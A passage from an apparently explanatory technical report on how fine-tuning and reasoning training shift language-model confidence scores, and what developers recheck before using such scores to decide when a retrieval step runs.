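Average token log-probability tended toward overconfidence in five of the six models. With Llama on SQuAD, 51% of examples became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. Flan-T5 showed the opposite tendency on translation, where 80% of examples became relatively underconfident.

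The researchers report that consistency-based scores tend toward underconfidence. For BART on translation, 54% of the examples shifted in that direction and 6% in the other. This result is less certain because the score, by their formula, rises when outputs disagree. Unless they reversed it for this analysis, the drop they interpret as lost confidence would mean that outputs agreed more, and they should have labeled it overconfidence.

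They also looked at pairs of examples that a score ranked correctly before an epoch of training and incorrectly after it. Suppose a right answer has a confidence of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.6. If training raises the wrong answer's confidence to 0.9 and leaves both answers unchanged, the ranking fails although accuracy stays the same. With token log-probability, reversals in confidence caused more failures than reversals in quality in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and task. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and mathematics, up to 99.9% of these reversals included a misleading change in confidence for an answer whose quality had not changed.

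One possible cause is familiarity. Fine-tuning concentrates probability on text like the training examples, so a question that resembles them can get a confident answer even if it is wrong. At all ten epochs, BART's confidence was higher on mathematics problems similar to the training data, and the effect measured 0.12 to 0.32 on the PRR scale. Flan-T5 showed no such effect on the same problems.

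Questions that look familiar could be a particular problem for a retrieval gate. A company might fine-tune a model on questions about its products, then ask about a product released later. The question would resemble the training data, but the model would never have seen the answer. If the model's confidence rises with that resemblance, the gate will skip a search it should have run.

### Reasoning models

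There is less evidence on reasoning training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration when confidence is measured by agreement between sampled answers. Such scores can still rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, and self-consistency did this fairly well in the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested.

Token scores can mislead when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written that the total is 408, it will almost certainly repeat 408 as its final answer, even if the calculation was wrong. The final answer's probability then mostly measures whether the model copied its own conclusion. A score that also covers the reasoning can reflect uncertainty at an earlier step.

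Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It answered 68.6% of the requests correctly, about the same as the base Llama 3.1 8B, and its ECE was 0.191, compared with 0.396 for the base model and 0.329 for the instruction-tuned one. However, the test allowed only 20 tokens per reply, too few for a normal chain of reasoning. A smaller model of the same kind used all 20 on reasoning and got every request wrong. The lower ECE was therefore measured on a reasoning model that answered almost immediately, which is not how developers normally use one.

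*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested 10 confidence methods on 11 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Most methods gave steady scores when only the wording of an answer changed, but their scores also changed too little when the meaning changed. These scores may mostly reflect the question rather than the answer.

The usual measures, ECE and AUROC, can miss this. In a simulation from the same paper, each question has a random difficulty that sets the chance of a right answer. A score equal to that chance, whatever the answer, has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A good estimate of difficulty is useful for deciding whether to search, but comparing answers written before and after retrieval requires a score that responds to the difference between them.

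### What to recheck after changing a model

After fine-tuning, the developer should first recheck how each signal ranks answers, because no later step can repair the ranking. A new threshold restores the old decisions if fine-tuning raises every score but keeps their order. But no single threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones once some wrong answers score higher than right ones. The developer should test each signal separately, since a combined score can hide the failure of one signal, and confirm that a higher value still means what the retrieval gate assumes.

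The best weights for combining the signals depend on how well each signal ranks answers and how correlated their errors are, and fine-tuning can change both. Reinforcement learning may push self-consistency to 1 on so many questions that it can no longer distinguish between them. Weights fitted before training would still give self-consistency the same influence.

New weights change the scale of the combined score, so the developer has to recalibrate it after setting them and then choose a new threshold. A gate that uses a single score needs the same check, because fine-tuning can raise the model's confidence without making its answers right more often, and the gate would then skip useful searches at the old threshold. The developer also has to measure the rescue and harm rates again, because a fine-tuned model may use documents differently.

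Only large failures will show up in a small sample. With 200 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a real fall of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.01.

Between full tests, an operator can track the share of questions whose confidence scores fall below the threshold without grading any answers. If that share changes sharply while users keep asking the same kinds of questions, the scores have shifted. The operator needs graded answers to tell whether the model's knowledge has also changed.
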